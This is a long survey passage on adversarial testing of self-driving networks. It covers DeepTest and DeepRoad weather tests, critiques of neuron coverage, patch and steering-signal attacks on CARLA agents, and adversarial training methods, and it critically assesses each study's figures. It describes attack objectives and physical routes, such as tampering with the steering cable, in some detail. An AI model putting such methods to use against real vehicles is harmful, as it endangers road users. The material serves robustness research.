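Tian and colleagues tested three networks from the Udacity competition, including Epoch, which DeepBillboard also attacked. They reported 6,339 erroneous behaviors at $\lambda=5$:

| Network | Simple transformations | Rain | Fog | Guided search | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chauffeur | 152 | 650 | 201 | 89 | 1,092 |
| Epoch | 129 | 64 | 135 | 65 | 393 |
| Rambo | 49 | 27 | 4,112 | 666 | 4,854 |

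Rambo's errors in fog make up 65% of the total. The number of errors also depends heavily on the tolerance $\lambda$. For simple transformations, it falls from 23,391 at $\lambda=1$ to 330 at $\lambda=5$ and 3 at $\lambda=10$.

To limit false alarms, the group dropped any simple transformation whose mean squared error differed from that on the original images by more than 0.03. This removes transformations such as large rotations, for which the human driver's steering angle is no longer correct. But it would also remove a realistic brightness change that made the network steer badly on most images, even though that is a serious fault.

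The group then checked the reported errors by hand and judged 130 of the 6,339, or 2%, to be false alarms. The share was 8% for simple transformations, 6% for the guided search, 3% for rain and under 1% for fog. Tian and colleagues call this check subjective, and the people who did it had also built the tool.

They also retrained Epoch on some of the foggy and rainy images. Its error on the rest fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain. However, they split images from the same recording at random, so many test images probably had near-duplicates in the training set.

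### DeepRoad's generated weather

DeepTest simulates rain by drawing lines over a clear image, and its fog looks like a smoke effect. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *DeepRoad*, argue that such images make it hard to tell whether the network or the test is at fault. They generated snow and heavy rain with UNIT, a GAN-based image-translation method.

UNIT trains an encoder and a generator for each kind of weather. The encoders convert images into the same type of code, which should describe the scene independently of the weather, so UNIT can encode a sunny image and decode it with the snow generator. Training doesn't require pictures of the same place in both conditions. The group used Udacity's sunny recordings and 1,000 frames each from YouTube footage of snow and rain, after removing images with visible windshield wipers.

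DeepRoad compares the steering angles the network predicts for the original and generated images, and counts an inconsistency when they differ by more than a set limit. The table shows the counts for the strictest and loosest limits.

| Network | Snow, over 10° | Snow, over 40° | Rain, over 10° | Rain, over 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 11,635 | 10,239 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Chauffeur | 4,839 | 653 | 710 | 71 |
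| Rwightman | 334 | 14 | 656 | 0 |

Only the looser limits protect against false alarms. Zhang and colleagues compared generated images with real ones by eye, but they do not report checking the inconsistencies.

All 5,279 of Autumn's inconsistencies in the rain exceeded 40 degrees. The group suggests that Autumn does badly because it has no memory of earlier frames. Another possible cause is that Autumn steers by optical flow. If UNIT adds slightly different rain or snow texture to each frame, the flow would contain movement that never happened, and the image transformation would cause part of the failure.

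Tian and colleagues say Udacity's steering angles are limited to 25 degrees in either direction. Within that range, a change of more than 40 degrees means going from a hard turn one way to a hard turn the other. Either Autumn's output must therefore have been far out of range, or the two studies used different scales.

### The case against neuron coverage

Several researchers doubt that activating more neurons makes a better test. In *Towards Improved Testing for Deep Learning*, Sekhon and Fleming (2019) cite an experiment in which 25 random inputs reached almost 100% coverage. They also found that tests could still reveal new errors after full coverage.

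That figure does not necessarily contradict the 2.5 to 3.9% in DeepXplore, because coverage depends on the network, the threshold and what counts as a neuron. The same DAVE-2 network has 1,560 neurons in DeepXplore and 82,669 in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020). DeepXplore probably counts each feature map (one filter's responses across the whole image) as a single neuron, as DeepTest does.

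*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2019) offers another explanation for the errors that coverage-guided tools find. When a coverage measure divides a network's behavior into small regions, adversarial examples appear in nearly all of them, while natural images are sparse. A tool that searches for errors will therefore find them whether or not it increases coverage.

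DeepXplore's objective directly rewards disagreement between networks. DeepTest's search rewards only coverage, but its results don't separate the effect of coverage from that of stacked distortions. DeepTest didn't apply its 0.03 filter to the guided search. Even at $\lambda=10$, 597 of the 820 errors from that search remained, compared with 3 of 330 for simple transformations.

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the assumption that higher coverage goes with better tests. They modified PGD and another standard attack with a term that raises coverage by spreading activity more evenly across each layer. With these attacks, they generated 2,095 sets of test images for eight networks, including two DAVE-2 steering networks. The table shows how many of 64 results supported the assumption and how many showed the opposite.

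| Quality of the test set | Strong positive correlation | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Finds errors | 2 | 33 |
| Images look natural | 1 | 44 |
| Outputs are varied | 3 | 21 |

These counts combine digits, small photographs and driving images, so they don't show how coverage performs on steering networks alone. The tests also use adversarial noise instead of weather, so they are good evidence against using coverage as a goal when generating attacks, but weaker evidence about using it to choose between fog and rain. Harel-Canada and colleagues don't call neuron coverage useless.

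### Replies and newer measures

Tian and colleagues had defended coverage by showing that it varies with the steering angle. The rank correlation was 0.78 for Epoch but only −0.10 for Chauffeur and −0.11 for Rambo. The two weak correlations are statistically significant because the samples were large, but they explain only about 1% of the variation in ranks. A correlation between coverage and the angle also doesn't show that coverage helps find wrong angles.

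Yan et al. (2020) reply that structural measures, which are based on activity inside the network, complement non-structural ones, and they identify practical uses for both kinds. This claim is more modest than saying that higher coverage means a safer network.

Neural Coverage (NLC), published in 2023, tries to improve the measure by considering how the outputs of a whole layer vary together. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) argues that NLC can fall when a tester adds a test and can change with the order of the tests. With such a measure, reaching a target value wouldn't be a sensible reason to stop testing. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 papers and still lists the link between structural coverage and the goals of testing as an open problem.

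### From wrong angles to wrong driving

DeepXplore, DeepTest and DeepRoad all ran networks on recorded images, so no car responded to the networks' errors. DeepXplore's abstract mentions self-driving cars crashing into guardrails, but these crashes were inferred from the steering output.

The seriousness of such an error depends partly on which angle the data contain. Tian and colleagues say the dataset contains the angle of the front wheels, but Harel-Canada and colleagues say it contains the angle of the steering wheel. Suppose Chauffeur, driving at 15 m/s, makes an error of 13.7 degrees, DeepTest's limit, for a single 50-millisecond frame and then steers straight. In the bicycle model, the car reaches the edge of its lane about 0.9 seconds later if the error is at the front wheels. If the error is at the steering wheel, this takes about 13 seconds, which leaves plenty of time to correct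 the error.

An error of 2 degrees at the front wheels is far below DeepTest's limit, but it takes the car out of its lane if it lasts for a second. Rain usually lasts much longer, so whether successive errors point the same way matters more than the size of any one error.

The number of flagged images is also a poor guide to the number of faults. Neighboring frames look almost the same, so Rambo's 4,112 errors in fog could come from one weakness. Pei and colleagues similarly note that small changes to one faulty image can produce many more faulty images with the same cause.

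Closed-loop tests avoid these problems by letting errors accumulate or cancel out. In the DeepManeuver experiments, some billboards sent the car off to the left even though the average steering error was to the right, so a test of the average error would have missed those failures.

### Applying the idea to current planners

Recent tests of multi-task planners include checks that work like metamorphic relations. Challenger re-rendered ordinary scenes, and RobustE2E applied fog and blur. UniAD's plans should have stayed almost the same in both cases, and the effects were small.

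As with weak image attacks, passing the weather tests may only mean that the planner makes little use of its cameras, since a planner that ignored them would pass every such test. Testers therefore also need changes that should alter the plan, such as a pedestrian added to the road ahead.

The BadDreamer experiments, which were meant to study a backdoor, also included a test of this kind. The planner should have yielded to the inserted delivery rider, but sometimes didn't, even with the clean world model.

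For vision-language driving models, testers can also change the text instruction. Rewording it should leave the path the same, while replacing "left" with "right" should change the path. A model that ignored the instruction would pass the first test and fail the second.

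## Whether end-to-end policies are more fragile than modular stacks

Very few experiments have tested end-to-end policies and modular stacks under the same attack. One reason to suspect that end-to-end policies are easier to attack is that they give engineers no list of detected objects or lane lines to inspect when the car steers the wrong way. In a modular stack, however, each stage relies on the output of the stage before it, so an attack on one stage can cause errors in all the later ones.

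### The case against each design

*AD$^2$* (2026), a study of attacks on end-to-end driving, describes these systems as fully differentiable from raw sensor data to control signals. An attacker who has the weights can therefore calculate directly how each pixel affects the car's motion. In a modular stack, the gradient usually stops at the first hand-written rule, such as a threshold that discards uncertain detections. Demontis and colleagues add that end-to-end training blurs the boundaries between perception, planning and control, which creates an attack surface that spans all three.

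The gradient saves the attacker time, but attacks can work without it, as the painted-line attack in CARLA did. The Dirty Road attack also succeeded, even though openpilot's controller isn't differentiable.

A better argument that end-to-end policies are more fragile is that a network like DAVE-2 can react to any pixel in the image. In a modular stack, a billboard can affect the planner only if the perception stage reports something that isn't there, misses something that is, or puts an object in the wrong place.

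The narrow interface has a drawback, though. Tampuu and colleagues give the example of a ball rolling onto the road. On a highway, hitting the ball may be less risky than braking hard, but a planner that receives only object locations can't compare these risks. If the planner brakes for every object, an attacker could exploit that by throwing a ball.

Errors can also spread from one stage to the next. Kapse describes how a misread traffic light can lead to a wrong path and then a collision. But later stages can sometimes absorb an error. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) cites earlier work in which attacks that caused more than 70% misdetection could still fail to affect a complete system with tracking, planning and control.

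A tracker, which keeps objects in memory between frames, shows how this is possible. Suppose an attack makes the detector miss a car in 70% of frames, independently each time. If the tracker is already following the car and drops an object only after 20 missed frames in a row (one second at 20 frames per second), the chance that it loses the car within three seconds is about 1%. Real misses cluster because neighboring frames show the attacker's pattern from almost the same angle, so a real tracker would lose the car more often. The same memory also helps an attacker who creates a false object, since the tracker may keep it after the pattern has left the view.

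### Stop and steer patches on three CARLA agents

*Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the most useful experiment on this question. It tested attacks on three complete open-source driving agents from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition, with their original weights, code and settings.

The three agents all use camera images, but their other inputs and their outputs differ. Rails also receives a navigation command, such as "turn right", and outputs steering, throttle and braking. NEAT receives GPS target points along the route and predicts waypoints. TCP receives both the command and the GPS targets, and predicts both waypoints and controls.

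A PID controller converts the waypoints into steering and throttle. It computes each command from the current error, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing. In NEAT and TCP, if the predicted waypoints point too far away from the next GPS target, the agent steers toward the target instead.

The attacker knows the network's weights but not the controller or the rules, and can't change the patch once it is in place. To stop a car that follows waypoints $(x_i,y_i)$, measured from its own position, the patch minimizes

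$$A=\sum_{i}\lVert(x_i,y_i)\rVert^2$$

This pulls all the planned positions back toward the car, so the path shrinks to a point. For Rails, the attack instead maximizes the braking command. The steering attack pushes the planned direction and speed toward values the attacker chooses.

Wong and colleagues chose a straight road and a right turn in a simulated town, where all three agents drove without infractions when not attacked. They recorded five drives along the straight road and eight through the turn, optimized the patches on the recorded images, and inserted the patches into the simulator. The stopping attacks used one patch of 4 m² and the steering attacks two patches of 6 m². The steering patches were meant to send the car into the opposite lane on the straight road and to make it drive straight on at the turn.

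| Agent | Stop patch | Steering patches | Steering patches, GPS rule switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | Car stopped | Planned direction changed, but the car kept its lane | Car left its lane |
| NEAT | Car stopped | Planned direction changed, but the steering hardly did | Steering still hardly changed |
| Rails | Car stopped | No test reported | No test reported |

The stop patch worked on every agent. Repeating the test three times on TCP gave the same result. Neither a patch of random noise nor one optimized without corrections for color and lighting stopped the car.

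The steering patches fooled the networks, but other parts of the agents overrode the networks' output. In TCP, the GPS rule did this, as the same patches caused a lane infraction once the group switched the rule off. To check this, the group simulated a perfect attack on the network by replacing the planned direction with a constant left turn. The cars left their lanes only when the GPS rule was off. The group calculated that the GPS rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of the town's locations.

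For NEAT, switching off the rule wasn't enough to make the attack work, and Wong and colleagues suspect that the PID controller absorbed the patch's effect. But the controller did carry out the constant left turn. The patch only made the network plan a weaker right turn, so the controller probably absorbed the change because it was small, and a stronger patch might still affect the car's steering.

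The GPS rule probably didn't help against the stop patch because it corrects only the direction of the path. Stopping is also a normal action, so a rule that overrides it would need independent evidence that the road is clear.

These results support a common argument for modular stacks, that conventional components can catch a network's mistakes. But Wong and colleagues tested only end-to-end networks with conventional parts attached, not modular stacks. Most open-source agents in the competition have a similar design to the networks they tested. Six of the nine that the group lists predict waypoints, which a controller then converts into control commands.

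The paper reports no steering test on Rails, which is the largest gap. Rails outputs its controls directly and doesn't use GPS targets, so it is the closest of the three to a pure end-to-end policy. If the GPS rule and the controller protected the other two, Rails should be much easier to steer off the road.

The evaluation also covers only two locations and includes no success rates. Daylight in the simulator bleached the patches' colors, so the group switched off the lighting effects on them, which probably made the attack easier than it would be with a printed patch. An attacker who knew the GPS rule could try to keep the false path just within its tolerance. In *Beyond Crash*, the attacker instead mounts a phone on the back of a vehicle ahead of the victim, so the pattern stays in view much longer than a fixed patch does.

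The GPS rule has disadvantages too. Wong and colleagues cite earlier research in which such rules caused errors in normal driving. The experiment also assumes that the attacker can't change the GPS signal. A false position might cause the rule to steer the car off course.

### Attacks on the control signal

Another kind of attack changes the steering command after the driving system has computed it, without tampering with the cameras. *Susceptibility of Autonomous Driving Agents to Learning-Based Action-Space Attacks* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) compares a modular agent with an end-to-end one under this attack. The attacker has to break into the car's internal network or disturb the cable to the steering motor with electromagnetic interference. Wu and colleagues suggest that an accomplice could install the equipment during maintenance.

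In the test, a simulated car travels at 16 m/s on a freeway in CARLA and overtakes six cars traveling at 6 m/s. The attacker is a policy trained by reinforcement learning. It observes the traffic through its own camera, or only the car's movements through a motion sensor, and tries to cause a side collision during an overtaking maneuver. At each step of 0.1 seconds, the agent chooses a steering adjustment $u_t$, and the attacker adds $\delta_t$:

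$$a_t=(1-\eta)(u_t+\delta_t)+\eta\,a_{t-1},\qquad |\delta_t|\le\varepsilon$$

Here $a_t$ is the steering command on a scale from −1 to 1, and $\eta$ is the share of the previous command that the car retains. The group's later paper sets $\eta$ to 0.9, so an attacker with a budget of $\varepsilon=1$ can change the command by at most 0.1 in one step. After ten steps at full budget in the same direction, the command has shifted by $1-0.9^{10}\approx0.65$, almost two thirds of full steering, unless the agent steers against it. The agent's own adjustments also run from −1 to 1, so up to this budget it can in principle cancel the attack completely. The experiment therefore mainly tests how quickly and accurately each agent corrects its course.

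The modular agent was CARLA's built-in Autopilot, which plans a route from map data and follows it with PID controllers. The end-to-end agent was a network trained with reinforcement learning to turn images into steering and throttle adjustments. Neither crashed without an attack. The group ran ten drives at each of 13 attack budgets from 0 to 1.2.

| Measure under the camera-based attack | Modular | End-to-end |
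|---|---|---|
| Average attack effort above which most attacks succeeded | about 0.6 | about 0.5 |
| Average time to a collision in successful attacks | 1.14 s | 0.87 s |
| Shortest time to a collision | 0.9 s | 0.3 s |

The modular agent also stayed closer to its planned path under weak attacks. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the PID controller, which corrects every deviation from the path immediately. The network was trained on a reward that combined path following with speed and safety, so it may have given up some accuracy to go faster.

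The evidence for the modular agent's "superior resilience," claimed in the abstract, is thin. The two effort thresholds are approximate readings from a plot and differ by only 0.1. Both agents crashed under strong attacks, on average in less than the 1.25 seconds the paper gives as the best human reaction time.

The group's follow-up, *Resilient Path Tracking of Autonomous Driving under Few-shot Action Space Attacks* (Wu, Lou and colleagues, 2025), also qualifies the result, because which design looks more resilient depends on the size of the attack. The modular agent was again steadier under weak attacks, but "highly susceptible" under strong ones. The end-to-end agent coped better with strong attacks but was less precise under weak attacks and in normal driving.

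The follow-up added a third agent, a learned policy that receives eight numbers from the upstream modules instead of images. These include the direction to the next waypoint, the car's speed and the three error terms that a PID controller uses. The agent was stable under weak attacks but got much worse above a certain attack strength, so giving a learned policy modular inputs didn't combine the advantages of both designs.

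Neither paper tests the main argument against end-to-end policies, because the attack starts after perception has finished. The comparison also gives the agents different inputs. Autopilot uses map data, while the network receives images in which the simulator has already labeled every pixel as road, car or something else, so neither agent has to recognize anything in an ordinary camera image.

He and Mori (2024) found a similar split within a single, much simpler agent. Their reinforcement-learned driver withstood false sensor readings but was vulnerable to direct changes to its actions. It could choose from only five steering values, so small sensor errors rarely changed its choice. A policy that can choose any angle would probably lack this robustness.

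### A modular agent with a learned steering stage

Most modular stacks now contain neural networks, so an attacker can use gradients to attack individual stages. In *Adversarial Robustness of Modular Autonomous Driving Agents for Lane Keeping*, a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, Dinashi (2026) tested a lane-keeping agent with two learned stages in CARLA. One network detects the lane, and a second computes the steering angle from the camera image and the detected lane.

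The attacker has access to the weights and alters the images digitally, using FGSM or PGD. Dinashi targeted either the lane detector or the steering network. In one configuration, the altered image also reached the steering network. The car drove with the resulting commands, and Dinashi measured how often it failed and how soon.

Attacks on the steering network quickly made the car fail, while attacks on the lane detector needed much larger changes to do similar damage. Optimized noise increased the error of the steering predictions by orders of magnitude, but random noise of the same size hardly affected them.

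Dinashi concludes that a modular design isn't necessarily robust, and the results support this. But the weak stage, the steering network, receives the camera image directly, much as DAVE-2 does, with the detected lane as an extra input. The attack that had to pass through the detected lane was less effective, which fits the argument that a narrow interface protects the later stages. A proper test would remove the camera image from the steering network's input and repeat the attack. A steering network that received only lane lines could still fail, but the attacker would have to change the detected lines.

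The Dirty Road attack could make a car leave its lane in as little as 1.3 seconds, according to *Security of Deep Learning based Lane Keeping System under Physical-World Adversarial Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020), an early paper on the attack. Openpilot's hand-written planner didn't prevent this because it depended entirely on the fooled network, whereas TCP's GPS rule used information that the patch couldn't change.

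### Attacks on small robot cars

Nguyen and colleagues tested two small robot cars, a JetRacer and a Yahboom X3. A network takes in a view of the road and outputs a target point, which a simple controller turns into steering. Each run had 5 seconds of normal driving followed by 8 seconds of attack, with ten runs per setting. The table gives the Yahboom results.

| Attack | Steering deviation | Change in processing time | Fall in frame rate |
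|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing the network's output | 0.72 | +2.1% | 0.3% |
| PGD on the camera image | 0.42 | +3,360% | 68.5% |
| Projecting false lane lines onto the floor | 0.27 | −6.5% | 4.0% |
| Delaying or dropping frames | under 0.1 | moderate | about 75% |

The deviation is the difference from the average steering in a clean run, on the car's own scale, so ordinary steering in a curve adds to it.

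Replacing the output had the largest effect, as expected, because only a few safety limits check the network's commands before they reach the motors. These limits rarely took effect. When the attacker changed the output by more than 50%, the car switched to cautious driving in only 1.8% of trials.

The PGD result is hard to interpret. Running the attack on the car's computer cut the frame rate by more than two thirds, so part of the deviation may come from outdated images. Most of the change to the images was also probably random noise. Each pixel could change by up to 1 on the network's normalized input scale, and the attack started from a random point within that range, but its ten steps of 0.01 could move a pixel by only 0.1 from there.

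Nguyen and colleagues tested no modular stack, so their results don't bear directly on the comparison. The results do show that where an attacker enters the system matters a great deal. The JetRacer was 18% more susceptible to changed outputs than the Yahboom. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the JetRacer's simpler control system, but the two cars also differ in their wheels, cameras and computers.

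### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison would differ only in architecture. In practice, four things have to match:

- **Sensors.** If only the modular stack has lidar, a patch that fools the cameras will do it less harm, but an end-to-end policy with lidar might resist the patch too.
- **Attack budget.** Both systems should face the same size of patch or noise and an attacker with equal knowledge. The attacker should also optimize separately against each complete system, including its rules. Noise copied from one system to another mainly measures transfer.
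- **Scenes.** The researcher should choose them before seeing where either system fails.
- **Driving skill.** Both systems should drive about equally well without an attack. Otherwise, a weak driver's ordinary mistakes will look like vulnerability.

A fair comparison also has to measure the same outcome for modular and end-to-end systems, preferably collisions or lane departures. According to *AD$^2$*, most attack studies on modular systems target a single task, such as object detection or lane detection. Tests on end-to-end policies more often measure the steering or the planned path. Comparing a 90% success rate at hiding a car from a detector with a 40% collision rate for an end-to-end planner therefore doesn't show which system is safer.

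| Study | Modular system | End-to-end system | Main obstacle to a comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, both papers | CARLA's Autopilot | Reinforcement-learned network | Different inputs, and the attack bypasses perception |
| Wong and colleagues | None | Three agents, two of them with a GPS rule | Different cameras and resolutions, and no steering test on Rails |
| Dinashi | Two learned stages | None | No end-to-end agent |
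| Nguyen and colleagues | None | One road-following network | No modular stack |
| Song and colleagues | Autoware | Openpilot, partly learned | Different driving tasks |

None of these studies meets all four conditions. Wu and colleagues come closest among the studies that test both designs, since their agents faced the same budgets in the same traffic and neither collided when there was no attack. But they ran only ten drives per budget, and reliably distinguishing a 50% collision rate from a 60% one would take almost 400 drives per system.

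The best-controlled evidence comes from testing TCP with and without its GPS rule, because the sensors, weights, scene and patches all stayed the same. Researchers could extend this approach by training two networks with the same image backbone, one that plans a path directly from camera images and one that outputs objects and lane lines for a hand-written planner. After matching the two systems on clean driving, they would attack each one through its whole pipeline, using a smooth approximation of the planner's rules to obtain gradients. Repeating the test with the same GPS rule added to both systems would separate the effect of the architecture from the effect of the rule.

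### Which side the experiments support

The argument that end-to-end networks are more fragile rests mostly on plausible reasoning, though experiments support part of it. Without its GPS rule, TCP's network steered the car out of its lane, and the attacks on Dinashi's agent worked best where the camera image reached the steering directly. But there is no direct evidence that a complete modular stack would have resisted the same patches.

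Differences within each group also seem large. In the DERAIL tests, Bouzidi and colleagues found that patches raised the share of plans with an unsafe time to collision from 4.9% to 22.8% for DiffusionDrive but barely affected GTRS-Dense, which is also an end-to-end planner. They warn that GTRS-Dense's result reflects the limits of the patch more than real robustness, because digital noise did degrade its performance. RobustE2E also found that one end-to-end planner, UniAD, lost less accuracy than another, ST-P3.

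Modular stacks also fail, as when Autoware crashed into the stopped police car. An end-to-end policy might have made the same mistake, but a hand-written planner does not rule out such crashes.

The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that a check can limit an attack on the network if it uses information the attacker can't alter and covers the action the attacker wants. TCP's GPS rule met both conditions for steering but didn't cover braking, and the stop patch worked. The claim applies to both architectures, because engineers can add such checks to an end-to-end policy, and a modular stack may lack them if all its stages depend on one camera network.

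## Adversarial training and robust optimization

A rule such as TCP's GPS check limits what a fooled network can do, but the network stays as easy to fool as before. Adversarial training changes the network. The program repeatedly generates an attack against the current policy, then adjusts the policy's weights $\theta$ so that it drives correctly despite the attack:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}\ \mathcal L\big(\pi_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

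Here $y$ is the correct output for the input $x$. The inner maximization is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimization trains the policy against the strongest attack. No program solves the inner problem exactly, so the policy learns to withstand only the attacks that the search used in training can find.

The inner attacker depends on the policy and the type of attack. For a multi-task planner, it adds noise to the images and between the modules. For a reinforcement-learned agent, it is usually a second network that falsifies the agent's observations. For hostile traffic, it is a program that chooses another car's path.

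### Noise at every module of a planner

*Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces MA²T, which fine-tunes already trained UniAD and VAD planners to resist adversarial noise. For UniAD, MA²T uses separate noise for each module and adjusts it with five PGD steps to increase the sum of the task losses. The planner was less robust when each module's noise targeted only the loss of the nearest task, or when all the noise targeted the planning loss.

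The training also shifts weight between the modules. Every 100 batches, the program compares each module's latest loss $L_j$ with the one before and updates the module's weight $W_j$:

$$R_j=\frac{L_j^{t-1}}{L_j^{t-2}},\qquad \gamma_j=\exp\Big(\frac{R_j-\bar R}{\sigma_R}\Big),\qquad W_j\leftarrow 0.2\,W_j+0.8\,\frac{N\gamma_j}{\sum_k\gamma_k}$$

$N$ is the number of modules, and $\bar R$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the ratios. If the map loss has fallen to 80% of its earlier value and the planning loss only to 95%, the planning loss gets more weight, which keeps an easy task from dominating training.

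The group probably didn't run the formula it published. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the largest $\gamma_j$ at least about six times the smallest, however similar the losses are, but the three final weights the group reports are between 0.981 and 1.023. The paper's pseudocode also inverts the ratio, which would favor the modules that improve fastest.

The table shows the planning error in meters on nuScenes. "Other training" is the average of four standard kinds of adversarial training, which alter only the images. AutoAttack is a suite of strong attacks.

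| Attack | UniAD, original | UniAD, other training | UniAD, MA²T | VAD, original | VAD, other training | VAD, MA²T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.08 | 1.42 | 1.28 | 0.73 | 1.24 | 1.08 |
| FGSM | 2.18 | 1.37 | 1.62 | 0.96 | 1.34 | 0.94 |
| PGD | 2.43 | 2.10 | 1.72 | 0.93 | 1.30 | 0.89 |
| AutoAttack | 2.55 | 2.42 | 1.78 | 1.35 | 1.43 | 1.24 |

The MA²T abstract claims absolute improvements of 5 to 10% over other adversarial training, which is hard to relate to planning errors in meters. For UniAD, MA²T was clearly better against strong attacks, although the standard methods did better against FGSM. For VAD, MA²T lowered the planning error by 0.02 to 0.11 m under the six attacks tested but raised it by 0.35 m on clean images. The defended VAD also planned better under PGD than on clean images, which is hard to believe and may be due to an error in the table.

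For the closed-loop test in CARLA, the group computed one noise pattern from simulator images and added it to the camera input. VAD's driving score fell from 37.7 to 25.6 under attack. The results table gives a score of 35.4 after MA²T training, but the text gives 26.87, which would mean almost no recovery. The table's figure is more plausible, because VAD's success rates in overtaking and emergency braking fell to zero under attack and recovered to 16.7% and 11.8% after the training. UniAD's score fell only from 39.4 to 37.9, so the training had little lost performance to recover.

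### Drivers and attackers with different goals

In IGCARL, their 2025 training method, Fan and colleagues reward the attacker only for collisions, because an attacker who minimizes the agent's reward may prefer to stop the car. Let $v$ be the car's speed and let $c$ be 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The two rewards are

$$r=\frac{v}{v_{max}}-c,\qquad r^{adv}=c$$

Their sum is $v/v_{max}$, which changes from step to step, so the game isn't zero-sum. Game theorists call it general-sum.

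The attacker falsifies the observations much as the adversary in *Less is More* does, but it can attack at every step. The agent learns to drive under these attacks, subject to two constraints:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_i Q_i^{adv}(o,a)\big]\le 0.01,\qquad \mathbb{E}\,\lVert\pi(o)-\pi(o')\rVert^2\le 0.01$$

$Q^{adv}$ is the attacker's estimate of how likely an action is to end in a collision. The left constraint uses this estimate to limit the collision risk of the agent's actions on the true observation $o$, so that training under attack doesn't degrade driving without an attack. The right constraint keeps the agent's action on the falsified observation $o'$ close to its action on $o$. Each constraint has a penalty weight that grows while the agent violates it and shrinks otherwise.

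CARRL, the method in *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, uses the same two rewards but lets the attacker act in at most 5 of the 30 steps of a drive, because constant attacks would teach the agent to expect danger everywhere. At most a sixth of the training data then contains attacks, so CARRL stores attacked and normal steps separately and draws half of every training batch from each store.

Its consistency constraint applies only to the attacked steps. Normal steps have zero deviation, so averaging over a batch in which half the steps are normal would allow the agent twice the intended deviation under attack.

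Both groups tested their agents on unprotected left turns in SUMO. The table gives the percentage of successful drives for each limit on the change to the observations. DARRL is an earlier robust method that trains against one-step attacks.

| Limit | IGCARL study: SAC | DARRL | IGCARL | CARRL study: SAC | DARRL | CARRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100 | 98.5 | 100 | 89.2 | 81.7 | 100 |
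| 0.01 | 99.2 | 97.4 | 96.0 | – | – | – |
| 0.03 | 35.4 | 57.3 | 74.5 | 43.0 | 48.2 | 96.3 |
| 0.05 | 6.5 | 68.2 | 87.2 | 12.8 | 42.2 | 95.6 |
| 0.07 | – | – | – | 9.2 | 34.8 | 61.3 |

IGCARL's advertised gain of at least 27.9% is relative and corresponds to 87.2% against 68.2%, or 19 percentage points. At the smallest perturbation limit, IGCARL did slightly worse than both alternatives. Its success rate also rose when the limit grew from 0.03 to 0.05. A larger limit allows every change that a smaller one does, so the best possible attack can't become weaker. Unless a separate agent was trained for each limit, the attacker at 0.05 was weaker than it could have been.

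CARRL's claimed reduction in collisions of at least 22.66% is in percentage points and comes from the row for 0.07. In that row, CARRL has a success rate of 61.33% and a collision rate of 38.67%, while the best competitor, a version of SAC with a safety constraint, has a success rate of 38.67% and a collision rate of 61.33%. The reported spreads are also the same. This may be a coincidence, but it could also be a copying error, which would affect the claimed reduction.

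DARRL's success rate at 0.05 is 68.2% in one study and 42.2% in the other. This difference is larger than IGCARL's lead over DARRL, so the two methods can't be ranked by comparing results from their separate papers.

### Generating hostile traffic and retraining

CAT, short for closed-loop adversarial training, dates from 2023. It starts from a recorded traffic scene, and a traffic prediction model proposes several paths for one nearby car. The program picks the most dangerous plausible path, trains the agent against it, and chooses again as the agent changes. Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, write the choice as a product of three probabilities:

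$$\tau^*=\arg\max_{\tau}\ P(\tau\mid X)\;P(\tau_{ego}\mid\tau,X,\pi)\;P(\text{collision}\mid\tau_{ego},\tau)$$

CAT scores each candidate path $\tau$ by multiplying the likelihood that a driver in scene $X$ would take it, the likelihood that the agent $\pi$ would respond with path $\tau_{ego}$, and the likelihood that the two paths collide. If the second factor is the same for two candidates, it can be left out of the comparison. A path with a likelihood of 10% and a collision probability of 50% then scores 0.05, while a reckless path with a likelihood of 1% and a certain collision scores 0.01, so CAT picks the first path.

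The prediction model doesn't learn from the agent. As the agent improves, its remaining failures move to paths that the model rarely proposes. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) identifies this as a main weakness of such methods and proposes ADV-0, which trains the attacker as well as the agent.

ADV-0 treats the driver and the attacker as exact opposites. In theory, its best attacker draws paths from

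$$P^*(\tau\mid X)\ \propto\ P(\tau\mid X)\,\exp\!\big(-J(\pi,\tau)/T\big)$$

where $J$ is the agent's total reward when the other car drives path $\tau$, and $T$ is a temperature that sets how strongly the attacker prefers harmful paths. If two equally likely paths differ by 0.2 in reward, the more harmful one is 7.4 times as likely at $T=0.1$ and only 1.04 times as likely at $T=5$. The best results came at 0.1. Always choosing the worst path overwhelmed the agent early in training.

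To approximate this distribution, the program estimates the reward for each candidate by laying its path over the agent's recent paths in the same scene, without running the simulator. It sorts the candidates into pairs, marks as preferred the path that leaves the agent with less reward, and fine-tunes the path generator with the same kind of preference loss as SAGE. The agent then trains against the new generator, and the cycle repeats. In a test with 12,800 full simulations, attacks chosen by the shortcut were somewhat weaker, leaving the agent with a reward of 29.9, compared with 27.6 for attacks chosen by simulation.

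IGCARL and ADV-0 give the attacker different goals, and each choice makes sense in its own setting. In IGCARL's SUMO environment, the reward is mostly for speed, and a crash subtracts one point. ADV-0's agents face heavy penalties for crashing and for leaving the road, so an attacker that minimizes their reward has good reason to cause both. It can also expose failures that a collision-only attacker would ignore, such as a car stalling at an intersection.

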